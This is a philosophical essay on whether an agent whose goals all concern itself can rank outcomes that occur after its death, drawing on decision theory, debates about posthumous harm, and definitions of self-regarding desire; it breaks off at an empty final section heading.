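# Whether an agent with purely self-referential goals can have preferences about a world in which it no longer exists

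## The puzzle and the ideas it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action in pursuit of goals. Most people have some goals that concern the world at large, such as an end to malaria, and some that concern themselves, such as their own comfort. A goal is self-referential if stating it requires mentioning the agent who has it. An agent with purely self-referential goals has only goals of this kind.

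If an agent cares only about itself and is mortal, its choices will have effects after it is gone. It is not obvious whether the agent can prefer one later world to another, must be indifferent between them, or has no ranking of them at all.

### Ada's choice

Ada will die on Friday. On Thursday she chooses which of two arrangements, L or D, takes effect on Saturday. The people who outlive her will live well under L and die under D. Ada's own experiences will be the same either way.

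That last condition requires further assumptions. If Ada chose D and remembered it, she might spend Friday feeling guilty, and guilt is an experience. If her family knew what was coming, they would behave differently at her bedside. So suppose that Ada forgets her choice the moment she makes it, that nobody else learns of it before Saturday, and that there is no afterlife from which to watch. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes a well-known similar case, in which an asteroid destroys all life on earth thirty days after you die. Much in his case depends on whether people know about the asteroid in advance, because knowing would spoil the lives they are still living, an effect that Ada's case rules out.

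There are three answers to the question of how Ada ranks L and D:

- She prefers L. (A spiteful Ada might prefer D. For present purposes that is the same kind of answer, since she still ranks one above the other.)
- She is indifferent: she ranks the two exactly level.
- She has no ranking: she holds neither above the other, and does not hold them level either.

Almost anyone in Ada's place would readily choose L, because almost everyone cares about other people. Ada has only self-referential goals, so what she would choose is much less clear. If she enjoys thinking of herself as kind, that gives her a reason on Thursday to perform the act of choosing L, but it doesn't answer the puzzle, which is about how she ranks the two Saturdays.

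### Preferring on Thursday what happens on Saturday

A preference is a ranking of outcomes that an agent holds when it chooses, whenever those outcomes occur. Ada's preference, if she has one, exists on Thursday, although the outcomes come on Saturday. People often confuse these two times, which makes it seem that somebody must exist on Saturday to have a preference about Saturday.

The Big Questions' blog post *After the Nightmare* (2012) shows how easily this happens. It asks what you should do if you must kill two of the four people in two childless marriages. You can kill one randomly chosen member of each couple, or both members of a randomly chosen couple. All four people want to be well remembered if they die, so they all ask you to take one from each couple, which leaves each victim with a loving spouse to remember them. But killing a whole couple leaves nobody widowed. The blog's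 readers split about evenly between those who thought you should respect a unanimous preference and those who thought the preferences of the dead do not count. Several equivocated, so the two sides are hard to count exactly.

In a comment on an earlier post, The Big Questions' *Another Nightmare* (2012), a reader points out that people care about what happens after they die, or nobody would write a will. The reader rightly concludes that since you decide while all four people are still alive, you should go by the utility functions they have then.

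The comment is right that a preference about Saturday can exist before Saturday. But people who write wills usually love somebody, so the existence of wills is poor evidence about an agent who cares only about herself. The readers were arguing over how much weight *you* should give to the wishes of people who will soon be dead, and nobody doubted that the four people had those wishes. In Ada's case, we first have to ask whether she has a wish about Saturday at all.

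A person may want money only as a means to what it buys. But a means has to come before its end, and everything in Ada's life comes before Saturday. Unless causes can run backwards in time, nothing that happens on Saturday can be a means to anything in her life. So if Ada prefers L, she cares either about L itself or about something later still.

Some agents don't face this difficulty. A machine whose only goal is that the universe contain as many paperclips as possible would want paperclips to go on accumulating after its destruction, because a paperclip made afterward adds as much to the total as one made before. The difficulty arises for Ada because, unlike the machine's goal, all of Ada's goals refer to the agent who holds them.

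### Utility functions

Decision theorists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. The numbers need not measure pleasure, benefit, or anything else an agent could feel. If Ada prefers L to D, a function that assigns 10 to L and 0 to D represents her preference, and so does one that assigns 3 to L and 2 to D. If she is indifferent between L and D, the two numbers must be equal.

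Fully described, the outcomes that receive these numbers are world-histories, which are complete courses of events, including what happens before the agent exists and after it dies. Ada is choosing between two world-histories that match in every respect she will ever notice but differ on Saturday. Both contain her whole life. So "the utility of L" represents where the entire history stands in her ranking on Thursday, not the utility *to Ada on Saturday* of what happens around her grave.

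Agents rarely know which world-history will result from what they do. For these cases the standard tool is expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. If an act *a* leads to outcomes w₁, w₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

EU(*a*) = p₁·u(w₁) + p₂·u(w₂) + …

Suppose Ada assigns utilities of 10 to L, 0 to D and 4 to a third arrangement, M, in which her survivors live but live badly. She can have M for certain, or toss a fair coin for L or D. The certain option has an expected utility of 4, and the coin toss has an expected utility of ½·10 + ½·0 = 5, so she tosses the coin.

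Now add 100 to every outcome. The certain option rises to 104 and the coin toss to 105, and Ada still tosses the coin. This holds in general. If u′(w) = u(w) + k for every outcome w, then

EU′(*a*) = p₁·(u(w₁) + k) + p₂·(u(w₂) + k) + … = EU(*a*) + k,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every act gains the same amount k, so the best act stays the best. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number is harmless for a similar reason.

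Other changes can alter Ada's choices. If we take the square root of each of her numbers, L becomes about 3.16, M becomes 2 and D stays at 0, so their order is unchanged. But the coin toss is now worth about 1.58, less than the 2 for M, so Ada declines it. Her choices between certainties depend only on the order of the numbers, but when she gambles, the size of the gaps matters too.

All this bears on a phrase that comes up often in discussions of death, that an agent's utility is "zero when it is dead". Taken alone, the phrase is empty. Add 7 to every outcome and the utility of being dead becomes 7, with no change in anything the agent does. What has content is the claim that all the outcomes in which the agent is dead get the *same* number, since that amounts to indifference between L and D. (It also matters how that number compares with the numbers for staying alive, if the agent can affect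 when it dies. Ada cannot.)

### Indifference, incompleteness and undefined utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet certain conditions will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of these conditions is completeness, which requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People who write about death sometimes treat being indifferent between two options as the same thing as having no ranking of them, but only the lack of a ranking violates completeness.

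Let D+ be the same as D, except that Ada gets a better supper on Thursday. She likes good suppers, so she prefers D+ to D.

If Ada is indifferent between L and D, she must prefer D+ to L, because she ranks D+ above D and D level with L. She will then let everyone who survives her die for the sake of a slightly better soup. Indifference is therefore a definite attitude, with ugly consequences for what she does.

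If Ada has no ranking of L and D, that conclusion does not follow. She prefers D+ to D, but she may still have no ranking of D+ and L. Perhaps she feels some affection for the people who will survive her and some resentment at being outlived, and has never settled how to weigh the two, which a better supper does not change. A single utility function cannot represent her preferences, because it gives each option a number, and of any two numbers either one is higher or they are equal. A set of utility functions can, under the rule that Ada prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. For example, one function might give 10 to L and 0 to D, and another 0 to L and 10 to D, with the supper adding 1 in both. Both functions rank D+ above D, but they rank D+ and L in opposite orders, so Ada has no ranking of D+ and L. She could equally lack a ranking because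 her goals do not concern anything as late as Saturday.

Having no ranking between L and D can also leave Ada worse off. Suppose she holds L+, which is L with the better supper, and someone offers to swap it for D. Nothing in her preferences forbids that swap, or a second one of D for plain L. She would then hold L, which she considers worse than the L+ she started with. If she were instead indifferent between L and D, she would prefer L+ to D and turn down the first swap. The usual defence is a rule against accepting any option worse than one she has already given up. The rule works, but it makes what Ada may choose depend on what she was offered earlier, which some people will find uncomfortable.

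Undefined utility is different again, because it is a fault in the representation and may not reflect Ada's attitudes at all. Suppose somebody models Ada with a function whose only input is her experience at a given moment. On Saturday she has no experience, so the function has no output. Similarly, an empty list of numbers has no average, which is different from having an average of zero or the same average as another list.

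The modeller can respond in several ways, with different results. She can stipulate a number for moments without experience. If the number is the same in L and D, the model represents Ada as indifferent. She can instead apply the function to all the experiences in a whole world-history. L and D contain exactly the same experiences of Ada's, so the model again represents her as indifferent. Or she can leave the function undefined, in which case the model implies nothing about Ada's choice. None of these results shows, without further argument, what Ada herself prefers. She may have a firm preference for L that the modeller's function can't represent.

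Infinite values cause a similar problem. Some people say that ceasing to exist would be infinitely bad for them. If Ada says this, L and D both have a value of minus infinity, and the difference between them is undefined.

### A man who puts his species second

Two commenters on an online forum argued over a question very close to Ada's, underneath an essay in favour of copying human brains into computers. One gave the other a dilemma to find out how much he cared about the world and how much he cared only about his perceptions of it. In scenario C, the second commenter's loved ones are alive and well, but he falsely remembers their deaths and will never see them again or learn the truth. In scenario D, his loved ones are dead, and he lives in a simulation. (This D is not Ada's D.) The second commenter later made the dilemma harder. He added convincing but hollow copies of his loved ones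 to the simulation, along with an endlessly fascinating virtual society, and in C he would now know about this virtual world but be unable to enter it.

He still chose C, because if his loved ones were alive he might one day find them again. His questioner replied that the scenario rules this out. The man chose C again, now because he might meet somebody else or come to terms with living alone. The questioner said that he would choose C too, simply because his loved ones would then be alive, and asked the man to imagine that the real state of things made no difference to his own prospects.

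The man also ranked his priorities. He most wanted to stay alive or, if that was impossible, for a viable breeding population of his species to survive. After that, he wanted to build good predictive models, and then to be able to change his surroundings. Given these priorities, he chose C again. Neither scenario directly threatened his life, but D killed members of his species and so slightly reduced its genetic diversity for no gain. The questioner told him that he was allowed to value his loved ones for their own sake, without appealing to genes. The questioner then concluded that the man evidently had preferences about what happens after his death, so his utility function could not be zero in every case where he is dead.

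This argument is logically valid. The man ranks "I am dead and my species survives" above "I am dead and my species is extinct". Any function that represents this ranking must give the two outcomes different numbers, so it cannot give the same number to every outcome in which he is dead, whether that number is zero or any other constant.

But the support for it comes from the second item on the man's list, which is explicitly about what he wants if he cannot survive, and not from the two scenarios. He is alive in both C and D, so his choice between them could show at most that he cares about facts he will never perceive. Even that is doubtful, because his reasons so often came back to his own prospects. And someone might care about unperceived facts while he is alive but be indifferent to what happens after his death.

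Another reader then challenged that item. The man had said that he valued the survival of his species intrinsically, meaning for its own sake, because the species is the source of so much else that he values. The reader pointed out that this reason describes valuing it as a means. The man agreed and said that "intrinsic" was the wrong term.

This concession weakens the argument more than anyone in the thread noted. If the species matters to him only for what it may lead to, he can rank two arrangements that leave the future open, because one makes the thing he wants more likely. It does not follow that he ranks two completed world-histories in which he is dead and the thing he wants never comes. He could be indifferent between those, and his utility function could be constant across a great many histories in which he is dead. Much depends on what he wants the species to lead to. One possibility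 he mentioned was that someone with his utility function might exist again some day, which would make the goal about himself after all.

He was never a purely selfish agent. He put his own survival firmly first, welcoming the thought of better kidneys but recoiling from the idea of a happier and cleverer being that would take him apart because it considered people like him a waste of matter. But he also had a second priority. As long as he can save himself, the first may determine most of what he does. In Ada's position he could not save himself whatever he chose, so the second would determine his choice between L and D. Ada has no such second priority, so if she is to rank the two Saturdays, the ranking has to come from goals that are all about her.

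## Whether a preference needs its holder to be alive when it is fulfilled

People who say they want humanity to carry on after their own deaths often get the reply "You'll be dead, so why should you care?" It sounds conclusive, but most of its premises go unstated. Addressed to Ada, with the gaps filled in, the argument goes something like this:

1. On Saturday, Ada will not exist.
2. Nothing can be good or bad for a person at a time when that person does not exist.
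3. So nothing that happens on Saturday can be good or bad for Ada.
4. Ada has reason to care only about what is good or bad for her.
5. So Ada has no reason to care what happens on Saturday.

Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that Ada *cannot* care about Saturday. That does not follow, since people want plenty of things that they have no reason to want. ("Care" is also a loose word. Scheffler (2024) treats caring about a thing, valuing it and finding it important as related attitudes that differ in some respects.)

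People who use the argument often run together three claims:

- On Thursday, Ada can have a preference about Saturday.
- That preference gives her a reason to act on Thursday.
- If Saturday goes the way she preferred, this benefits her, even though she is dead.

A father who insures his life prefers that his children have the money if he dies, and this gives him a reason to pay the premiums. He can have this reason without believing that the payout will benefit him. So someone can accept that we have preferences about times after our deaths, and reasons to act on them, while denying that the dead benefit when those preferences are fulfilled.

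### Preferences at a distance

Ada can have preferences about places where she is not. She can want there to be milk in the fridge while she is upstairs in bed, and she can want her brother to be well although he lives in another city. It would take some argument to show that she can't also have preferences about times when she is not alive, such as the Saturday after her death on Friday.

One could accept that Ada cares only about the signals that eventually reach her from the fridge and her brother, such as the sight of the milk or a cheerful phone call, and not about the fridge or her brother themselves. But then she must be indifferent to whether somebody beats her brother, as long as she never finds out. Some agents may be like that, but if Ada is one of them, it is because of what she wants and not because she is mortal.

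A different, psychological suggestion is that a mind may be able to store a preference only as a picture of itself enjoying the thing. A woman who says she values the existence of bandicoots would then really value thinking that bandicoots exist. If so, nobody can care about anything except their own mental states. This sweeping claim fits the father badly, because he would have to be just as satisfied with a forged insurance policy, as long as he never discovered the forgery.

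The comparison with space has a limit, because Ada exists somewhere else while the milk is in the fridge, but on Saturday she exists nowhere. Someone who thinks this difference matters can define "fulfilment" so that a preference counts as fulfilled only if its holder is alive at the time. But if agents could want only what they could have fulfilled in this sense, what they could want would depend on where they begin and end, which is notoriously vague. Ada on Thursday couldn't want anything for Friday if "Ada" refers to a single moment of a person, but she could want things for centuries after her funeral if it refers to everyone, past or future, who feels enough like her.

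The definition affects only how we describe Saturday's outcome. Ada ranks L and D on Thursday, and her ranking is the same whether or not we later call her preference fulfilled.

### Epicurus's argument

Around 300 BC, the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is not bad for the person who dies, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we do not exist. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, applies the same reasoning to events after a death. Harm needs somebody to suffer it, and Ada no longer exists after her death.

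This reasoning relies on premise 2 above, the Existence Requirement: an event is intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if that person exists at that time. "Intrinsically" means in itself, rather than because of what it leads to. Without that word the principle would be false. Suppose a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child, Jules, will be born two years later. The dumping can harm Jules, even though it happened before Jules existed, by causing an illness later. The illness is bad in itself, and Jules exists when it occurs. What happens on Saturday can't harm Ada in this way, because its effects will come even later, when she still doesn't exist.

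The Existence Requirement limits when something can be good or bad *for* somebody, but not what anybody can prefer, and Ada exists on Thursday, when she has her preference. The requirement also doesn't show that the preference gives her no reason to act. That conclusion depends on premise 4, that Ada has reason to care only about her own good. Epicurus's reasoning about existence doesn't support this premise, so the father can accept all of that reasoning and still keep paying his premiums.

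Ada's position is more awkward than the father's because all her goals are self-referential. If her only goal is her own good, she can rank L above D only if D is worse for her. Her choice of arrangement then depends on whether posthumous harm is possible, a question the father doesn't need to settle.

### What could make Saturday bad for Ada

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* sets out a common way to calculate how good or bad an event is for someone, called comparativism. Take the world in which the event happens and the most similar world in which it does not. In each world, add up everything that is intrinsically good or bad for the person, and then subtract:

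V(S, E) = IV(S, world with E) − IV(S, world without E)

V(S, E) is the value of event E for person S, and E is bad for S if V(S, E) is negative. IV is the total of the intrinsic goods and evils in S's life.

Let E be D taking effect, so that the world without E is the one with L. Suppose the goods in Ada's life add up to 100 and the evils to −40. On hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain are intrinsically good or bad for people, her life scores 60 in both worlds, because her experiences are the same in both. E is therefore worth 60 − 60 = 0 to her. If hedonism is true and Ada wants only her own good, she is indifferent between L and D.

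Other theories of a person's good give different results. On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whatever they feel or want. Heathwood points out that false belief might be on the list of bad things. Suppose Ada spends Friday believing that her neighbours will be alive at Christmas. The belief is true under L and false under D, though it feels the same to her. If a false belief takes away one point, D is worth 59 − 60 = −1, and she prefers L. This is a weak reason to save the lives of everyone who outlives her, but it breaks the tie.

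Most defenders of posthumous harm appeal to desires. On desire theories, it is bad for people when something they want doesn't happen, so if Zed wants to be cremated and his family buries him, that is bad for Zed.

This view needs some limits. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. This does not seem to make Parfit's life go better. He therefore proposed the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life.

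Parfit illustrated the theory with a parent in exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for the parent on the Success Theory, however much he wanted the child to live. The parent might object that he wanted to live the life of someone whose children do well, which sounds like a desire about his own life. Parfit replied that the child's death changes the parent only in the sense that Confucius changes whenever a man cuts his cheek shaving, because it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was cut.

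In another version of the case, the parent tries to give his children a good education, good habits and psychological strength, but he makes mistakes. One child's education leaves him unemployable, another has a breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. The parent wanted to be a successful parent, and he wasn't. On the Success Theory, this is bad for him even though he never finds out.

Now suppose that the children's lives go wrong only after the parent dies. Parfit thought that this would still be bad for the parent. If the exile's ignorance made no difference, why should his death matter, when it only ensures that he will never know?

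This inference is hasty, because the exile still exists while his son is stealing and the dead parent does not. Someone can accept that what you don't know can hurt you and still insist, with Epicurus, that you must exist to be hurt. Parfit was more cautious elsewhere in the book, where he imagined working for fifty years to save Venice and a flood destroying the city after his death. On the Success Theory, his life would have gone less well than people had believed. He called both this claim and its denial defensible.

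To answer Epicurus, defenders of posthumous harm have to say *when* the harm occurs. Most of those who appeal to desires say it occurs while the person is alive and has the desire. This is consistent with the Existence Requirement, and it reveals a gap between premises 2 and 3. Even if nothing can be bad for Ada *on* Saturday, something that happens on Saturday might be bad for her on Thursday.

Heathwood argues that this is not backward causation. In his example, Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last, but five years later she gives in and smokes another. This makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, but it does nothing to the earlier cigarette. Similarly, burying Zed makes it true that the desire he had while alive was frustrated. If having a frustrated desire is bad for him, it was bad for him then.

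The reply seems right about causation, but it strangely implies that the parent was already worse off in years when everything seemed to be going well, because of what would later happen to his children. Placing the harm at the time of the event instead also has strange results. Suppose Fabienne becomes a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers and wants them to have won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. On this view she was worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

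If the harm occurs after death, we must also either give up the Existence Requirement or find something that still exists to suffer the harm. In *Permanent Value*, Frugé tentatively suggests that people go on existing after death as abstract objects. He also proposes a weaker requirement, that things can have value for a person at a time only if that person is alive then or was alive earlier. This requirement is much easier to believe than the claim about abstract objects, and it would allow what happens on Saturday to be bad for Ada that day.

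But even if posthumous harm is real, it cannot give Ada a desire she lacks. On a desire theory, what happens on Saturday can be bad for her only if she already wants something that depends on it. If her only desire were that her desires come true, D would have nothing to frustrate.

The exiled parent does have a suitable desire. He cannot state his goal of being a successful parent without mentioning himself, so the goal is self-referential, and events after his death help to determine whether he achieves it. If Ada has a goal like this, and L serves it better than D, she can prefer L without caring about anyone else for their own sake. (The philosopher Mark Overvold would not have counted such a goal as part of her self-interest, because its fulfilment does not require her to exist at the time.)

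Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that the Success Theory leaves out too much. A sports fan may want her team to win as strongly as she wants anything in her own life, and its victory seems good for her. He may well be right, but his objection is to a theory of what benefits the fan, and no one disputes that she prefers her team to win.

### Desires that people have dropped

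The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, it would be odd to make him ride for the sake of the boy he once was. Parfit gave a similar example from his own life. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. As an adult he had no desire to write poems, and he thought most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write them. But if we can ignore desires that people no longer have, it seems we can ignore all the desires of the dead.

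Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, examined an argument of this kind. It starts from Parfit's view that a desire gives us no reason to act once we have stopped caring about it, and it ends by claiming that it does not matter whether events after our deaths fulfil or frustrate what we wanted. Luper found the argument equivocal and concluded that Parfit is not committed to its conclusion. (He also had doubts about Parfit's case for the starting point.)

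Saying that someone no longer has a desire can mean either that they changed their mind or that they died. According to *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024), Luper and others think this difference matters. They hold that a desire stops counting if the person abandons it, but that dying is not a way of abandoning it.

The philosopher David Boonin answers the objection differently. He first sets aside desires that are conditional on their own persistence. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want this only if you still feel like swimming then. If you don't, the desire is cancelled, and not swimming does not frustrate it. Desires about what happens after death are not usually like this. People who want to be cremated, for example, don't want it only if they still want it at the time of the cremation.

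That leaves unconditional desires that people later drop. Suppose Chris has wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday, whatever he might want by then. A week before the party his tastes start to change, and his friends play easy listening instead. Boonin accepts that the friends harm Chris, in that fewer of the desires he has over his whole life come true. But they benefit him if we count only the desires he has from his birthday onwards, and Boonin thinks that attending to this difference makes the harm acceptable.

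Asker argues that this does not help in every case. Alex wants his family to read Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" at his funeral. After careful thought he decides he wants her poem "On Aging" instead, and the family reads it. Alex has no remaining life in which to benefit, so both desires can count only towards his life as a whole. If they are equally strong, they cancel out, and it makes no difference to his good which poem the family reads. But most people would say the family should read the one he settled on.

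Asker therefore favours a revised principle, on which an event harms a person if the person wants something to be true, the event makes it false, and the person will not have abandoned the desire by the time the desire is about. On this principle, thwarting Alex's abandoned wish for "Still I Rise" no longer counts as harming him, but thwarting his final wish does.

Boonin sees no good reason to treat a desire that someone abandons differently from one that ends involuntarily. Intuitions about brain damage don't settle the matter, because they conflict. Asker imagines a man who, like Alex, chooses the poem "On Aging", but for his eightieth birthday, and then has a stroke that leaves him unable to have desires about poetry. It seems that his family should still read the poem. But Heathwood suggests that if Brandt's son lost his desire to ride the roller coaster because he hit his head, we could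 still ignore it when he turned fifty. Perhaps the cases differ because the son has had decades to form other desires about his birthday, while the old man has no new desire to replace his last one. If so, the dead are more like the old man, because they have no new desires either.

The philosopher Douglas Portmore raises another objection. If Alex keeps switching between the two poems until he dies, it seems arbitrary to count only the one he happened to want last. Asker replies that her principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, and that she could add a requirement that the desire be stable and long-standing. This reply is reasonable, since she is only trying to show that some posthumous harm exists, but it means her principle may not apply to people who die undecided.

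The dispute about past desires matters less to Ada's choice than it might seem. It is about how much her desires count towards her good, or what her survivors should do, once those desires are past. But when Ada chooses on Thursday, her preference about Saturday is a present one. Even someone who thinks past desires give us no reasons can allow her to act on the desires she has now.

But Ada's desires might be conditional on their own persistence. Parfit observed that this is natural when we want something for the satisfaction we expect from it, since getting it won't satisfy us once the desire has gone. Much of what a self-centred agent wants could be like this. Suppose Ada wants her portrait to hang in the town hall, but only for as long as she still wants it there. Then her death cancels the desire, and the desire gives her no reason to prefer that the portrait stay up after she dies.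 If she instead wants it to hang there for good, whether or not she is around to care, the desire isn't cancelled by her death, even though it is just as much about her.

### Bob and the paperclips

In an online discussion of the "you'll be dead" argument, one participant defended it by inventing a character called Bob, who aims to maximise his own utility. Bob does not plan to have children and thinks that people who want them are mistaken, but he agrees that a will is a sensible precaution once they have committed to having them.

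"His own utility" could refer to a function that represents Bob's preferences, or to his satisfaction or enjoyment. In the first sense, "own" only identifies whose preferences they are. The father with the insurance policy also maximises his own utility in this sense, and his utility function assigns different values to different outcomes in which he is dead. In the second sense, Bob does have a reason to ignore what happens after his death, because he will enjoy none of it. But that reason depends on his caring only about enjoyment, which does not follow from calling his goal "utility".

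An opponent of Bob's inventor wanted intelligent life to continue after his own death. The inventor suspected that he wanted this only for the sake of some other goal, as the paperclip machine wants nickel only for making paperclips. But the inventor accepted that a mortal paperclip machine would also plan for paperclips after its destruction.

Bob's opponent replied that this is caring directly about what happens after you die, and he was right. The comparison supports his view much more than Bob's, because the machine wants the nickel only as a means but wants the later paperclips for their own sake.

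Another forum user said that he expected no experiences after death, so he would be unable to tell later states of the world apart and they could not enter his calculations. Someone replied that he would surely refuse $1,000 a year for life if accepting meant that his family would be tortured a minute after he died. His argument overlooks that he can distinguish a tortured family from a safe one when he decides whether to take the money, even though he can't after his death. Still, refusing would show only that he is not purely selfish. Someone who cared only about his own experiences, and who could forget the terms as soon as he had agreed to them, could consistently take the money.

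Suppose we build a second machine, whose goal is to *see* as many paperclips as possible. Both machines know that they will be destroyed on Friday, and both can decide on Thursday whether a paperclip factory burns down on Saturday. The machine that wants paperclips to exist will save the factory, even if that means making somewhat fewer paperclips before Friday. The machine that wants to see them is indifferent. Neither machine will exist on Saturday, so the difference must come from what their goals are about. We can't tell which machine Ada resembles just from knowing that all her goals are about herself, because she might want to enjoy her portrait or want it to hang permanently.

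## What makes a goal purely self-referential

Wanting to enjoy a portrait and wanting it to hang for good are both desires about oneself, but only the second gives Ada any interest in Saturday. So we need to know which goals count as purely self-referential before we can say how an agent with no other goals ranks L and D. Several philosophers have tried to separate desires about oneself from other desires, and they drew the line in different places. They were working on other questions, such as whether people are selfish at heart, what gives someone a reason to go on living, or how self-sacrifice is possible.

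### Caring about oneself and caring about one's own

In *Self and others*, C. D. Broad (1971) described a view he called Ethical Neutralism. Neutralists hold that one person's good is objectively no more important than another's, and that our duty is to aim at the greatest total good. On this view, the fact that two people are distinct makes no ethical difference unless they also differ in what they are like or in how they are related to somebody. All neutralists therefore have the same ultimate end, whereas each egoist has a different one, his or her own good.

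Broad thought that common-sense morality is usually a form of what he called self-referential altruism. Ordinary people care about others for their own sakes, but they care more about their own children, friends and benefactors than about strangers. A mother may want her daughter to thrive for the daughter's sake, not her own, but we can't explain why she favours this girl over the girl next door without mentioning the mother.

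Broad contrasted concern of this kind with self-regarding desires, such as the desire for one's own survival, for one's own happiness, or for power over other people. You could want to be happy even if nobody else had ever existed, but you could hardly want to be admired, because admiration requires an admirer. The person admired need not be alive, though, which is why people can hope for fame after death.

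The philosopher Bernard Williams called a desire an I-desire if we cannot state its content without "I" or a related word such as "my". Wanting to be rich is an I-desire, because what I want is that *I* be rich, but wanting malaria to end is not. I-desires are not always selfish, since someone may badly want to be the person who rescues a stranger, and desires without an "I" in them are not always kind, as the paperclip machine shows.

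On a definition close to Williams's, a self-referential goal is one that we cannot state without mentioning the agent. (This leaves open whether the agent has to think of herself as "I" or could just use her name.) Suppose a man wants his daughter Clara to thrive. If he would go on wanting this for Clara even after discovering that she had never been his daughter in any sense, then "my daughter" is only his way of picking her out, and the goal is not self-referential. If he wants it for whoever is his daughter, the "my" is part of what he wants, and the goal is self-referential.

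Williams also distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from desires that are not. I want lunch tomorrow, but only on the assumption that I will be around to get hungry. Conditional desires like this can't help somebody decide whether to go on living. For that a person needs unconditional ones, which Williams called categorical desires.

An agent with categorical desires need not care what happens after its death. Suppose a composer wants to conduct the first performance of her symphony next spring. Her desire is categorical because she wants to stay alive in order to conduct it, rather than wanting to conduct it only if she happens to be alive. But if she dies this winter, nothing that happens in the spring can satisfy that desire, because she won't be the one conducting. An agent could have many categorical desires like this one and still be indifferent between L and D.

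### Overvold's existence rule

A puzzle about self-sacrifice led to a definition that explicitly mentions the agent's existence. By the 1970s, several philosophers had identified a person's self-interest with whatever that person would most want to do, all things considered, if fully informed. In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), Mark Overvold argued that this view makes self-sacrifice logically impossible.

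He imagined a man who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. The man has almost no assets except a huge life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. Four years later his eldest son starts college, and all four sons eventually graduate and live happily.

This looks like an extreme case of self-sacrifice, but the theory implies that the father sacrificed nothing. He knew what he was doing and did what he most wanted to do, so on the theory his suicide was in his own interest. Self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and contrary to the agent's self-interest. But a voluntary act is what the agent most wants to do, and the theory implies that such an act is in the agent's self-interest if the agent is fully informed. So on this theory, nobody can perform an act that meets all three conditions.

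Someone might object that people often do their duty when they don't want to. Overvold replied that he was using "want" for any motive, so someone who acts from duty wants to do it. This keeps the argument valid but makes the theory under attack harder to believe from the start, because it is not very plausible that whatever moves people to act is thereby good for them.

The same theory also makes it too easy to prove that everyone is selfish. If your self-interest is the satisfaction of all your preferences, you pursue it whenever you act on a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who believe all human action is self-interested would not be content with this proof, because they mean their theory to be an empirical one that observation could refute.

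One way out is to return to hedonism and say that the father gave up years of pleasure. Overvold thought that this left out too much, since knowledge, power and achievements may also be good in themselves. He preferred to keep desires but to count only some of them. On his rule, a desire for an outcome O counts towards a person's self-interest only if, for any time t,

necessarily, if O obtains at t, then the person exists at t.

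(He added that the desires must be rational, and that the person must know all the features and outcomes of the available acts.)

The father's wish that his sons go to college is not purely self-referential, because they can go to college when he no longer exists. His remaining interest is in a long and reasonably satisfying life, and suicide would deprive him of that. Killing himself to secure his sons' education can therefore be self-sacrifice, even if he wants their education more than anything else.

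The rule requires logical necessity, not causal necessity. Suppose an old man is the only person who ever waters a certain rose bush, so the roses will die if he does. The idea of the roses blooming without him is still not contradictory, so his desire that they bloom does not count towards his self-interest, though his desire to smell them does. Overvold allowed that things like the roses may affect a man's welfare by making him happy, but in that case the desire that counts is his desire to be happy.

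Whether "exists" means "is alive" sometimes matters. Suppose Ada wants to lie in the family vault on Saturday. If a dead person still exists as a corpse, Ada will exist on Saturday, and her desire passes the test as Overvold worded it. Richard Brandt later took the test to require that the agent exist "alive" at the time, which excludes Ada's desire. Brandt's reading suits Ada's puzzle better, because the puzzle stipulates that she no longer exists.

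Ada's portrait illustrates two kinds of goal. An existence-requiring goal is one that can be fulfilled only while the agent exists, such as enjoying the portrait. A self-relational goal is about other things, such as the agent's children, works or genes, because they are related to her. Ada has a goal of this second kind if she wants the portrait to hang permanently because it is a portrait of her.

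### Six desires compared

The definitions give the same answer for some desires and different answers for others. None of Broad, Williams or Overvold discussed all six desires below, so some of the answers apply their definitions to cases they did not consider.

| Desire | Self-regarding (Broad's term)? | I-desire? | Categorical? | Meets the existence rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
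| Staying alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fame after death | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| That my daughter thrives | No, but it fits self-referential altruism | Only if "my" is part of what I want | Yes | No |
| That my genes spread | No, but it refers to oneself | Yes | Yes | No |
| That paperclips exist | No | No | Yes | No |

The desire to stay alive is categorical, because it would be odd to want to stay alive only on condition that one stays alive. It can also be satisfied only if the agent exists, so a desire can be both categorical and existence-requiring.

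The desire to spread one's genes does not fit neatly into Broad's categories. Like a parent's love, it is directed at certain organisms because of how they are related to the agent. But someone could have this desire without caring how well those organisms live, in which case it is not altruism of any kind.

An agent with purely self-referential goals can have any desire in the table except the one for paperclips, though the desire about the daughter qualifies only if the "my" is part of its content. The term therefore covers both a glutton who wants a good dinner and a founder of a dynasty who wants descendants on the throne in five hundred years. Knowing that an agent's goals are purely self-referential is not enough to know how it ranks L and D.

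### Fame, reputation and the limits of the rule

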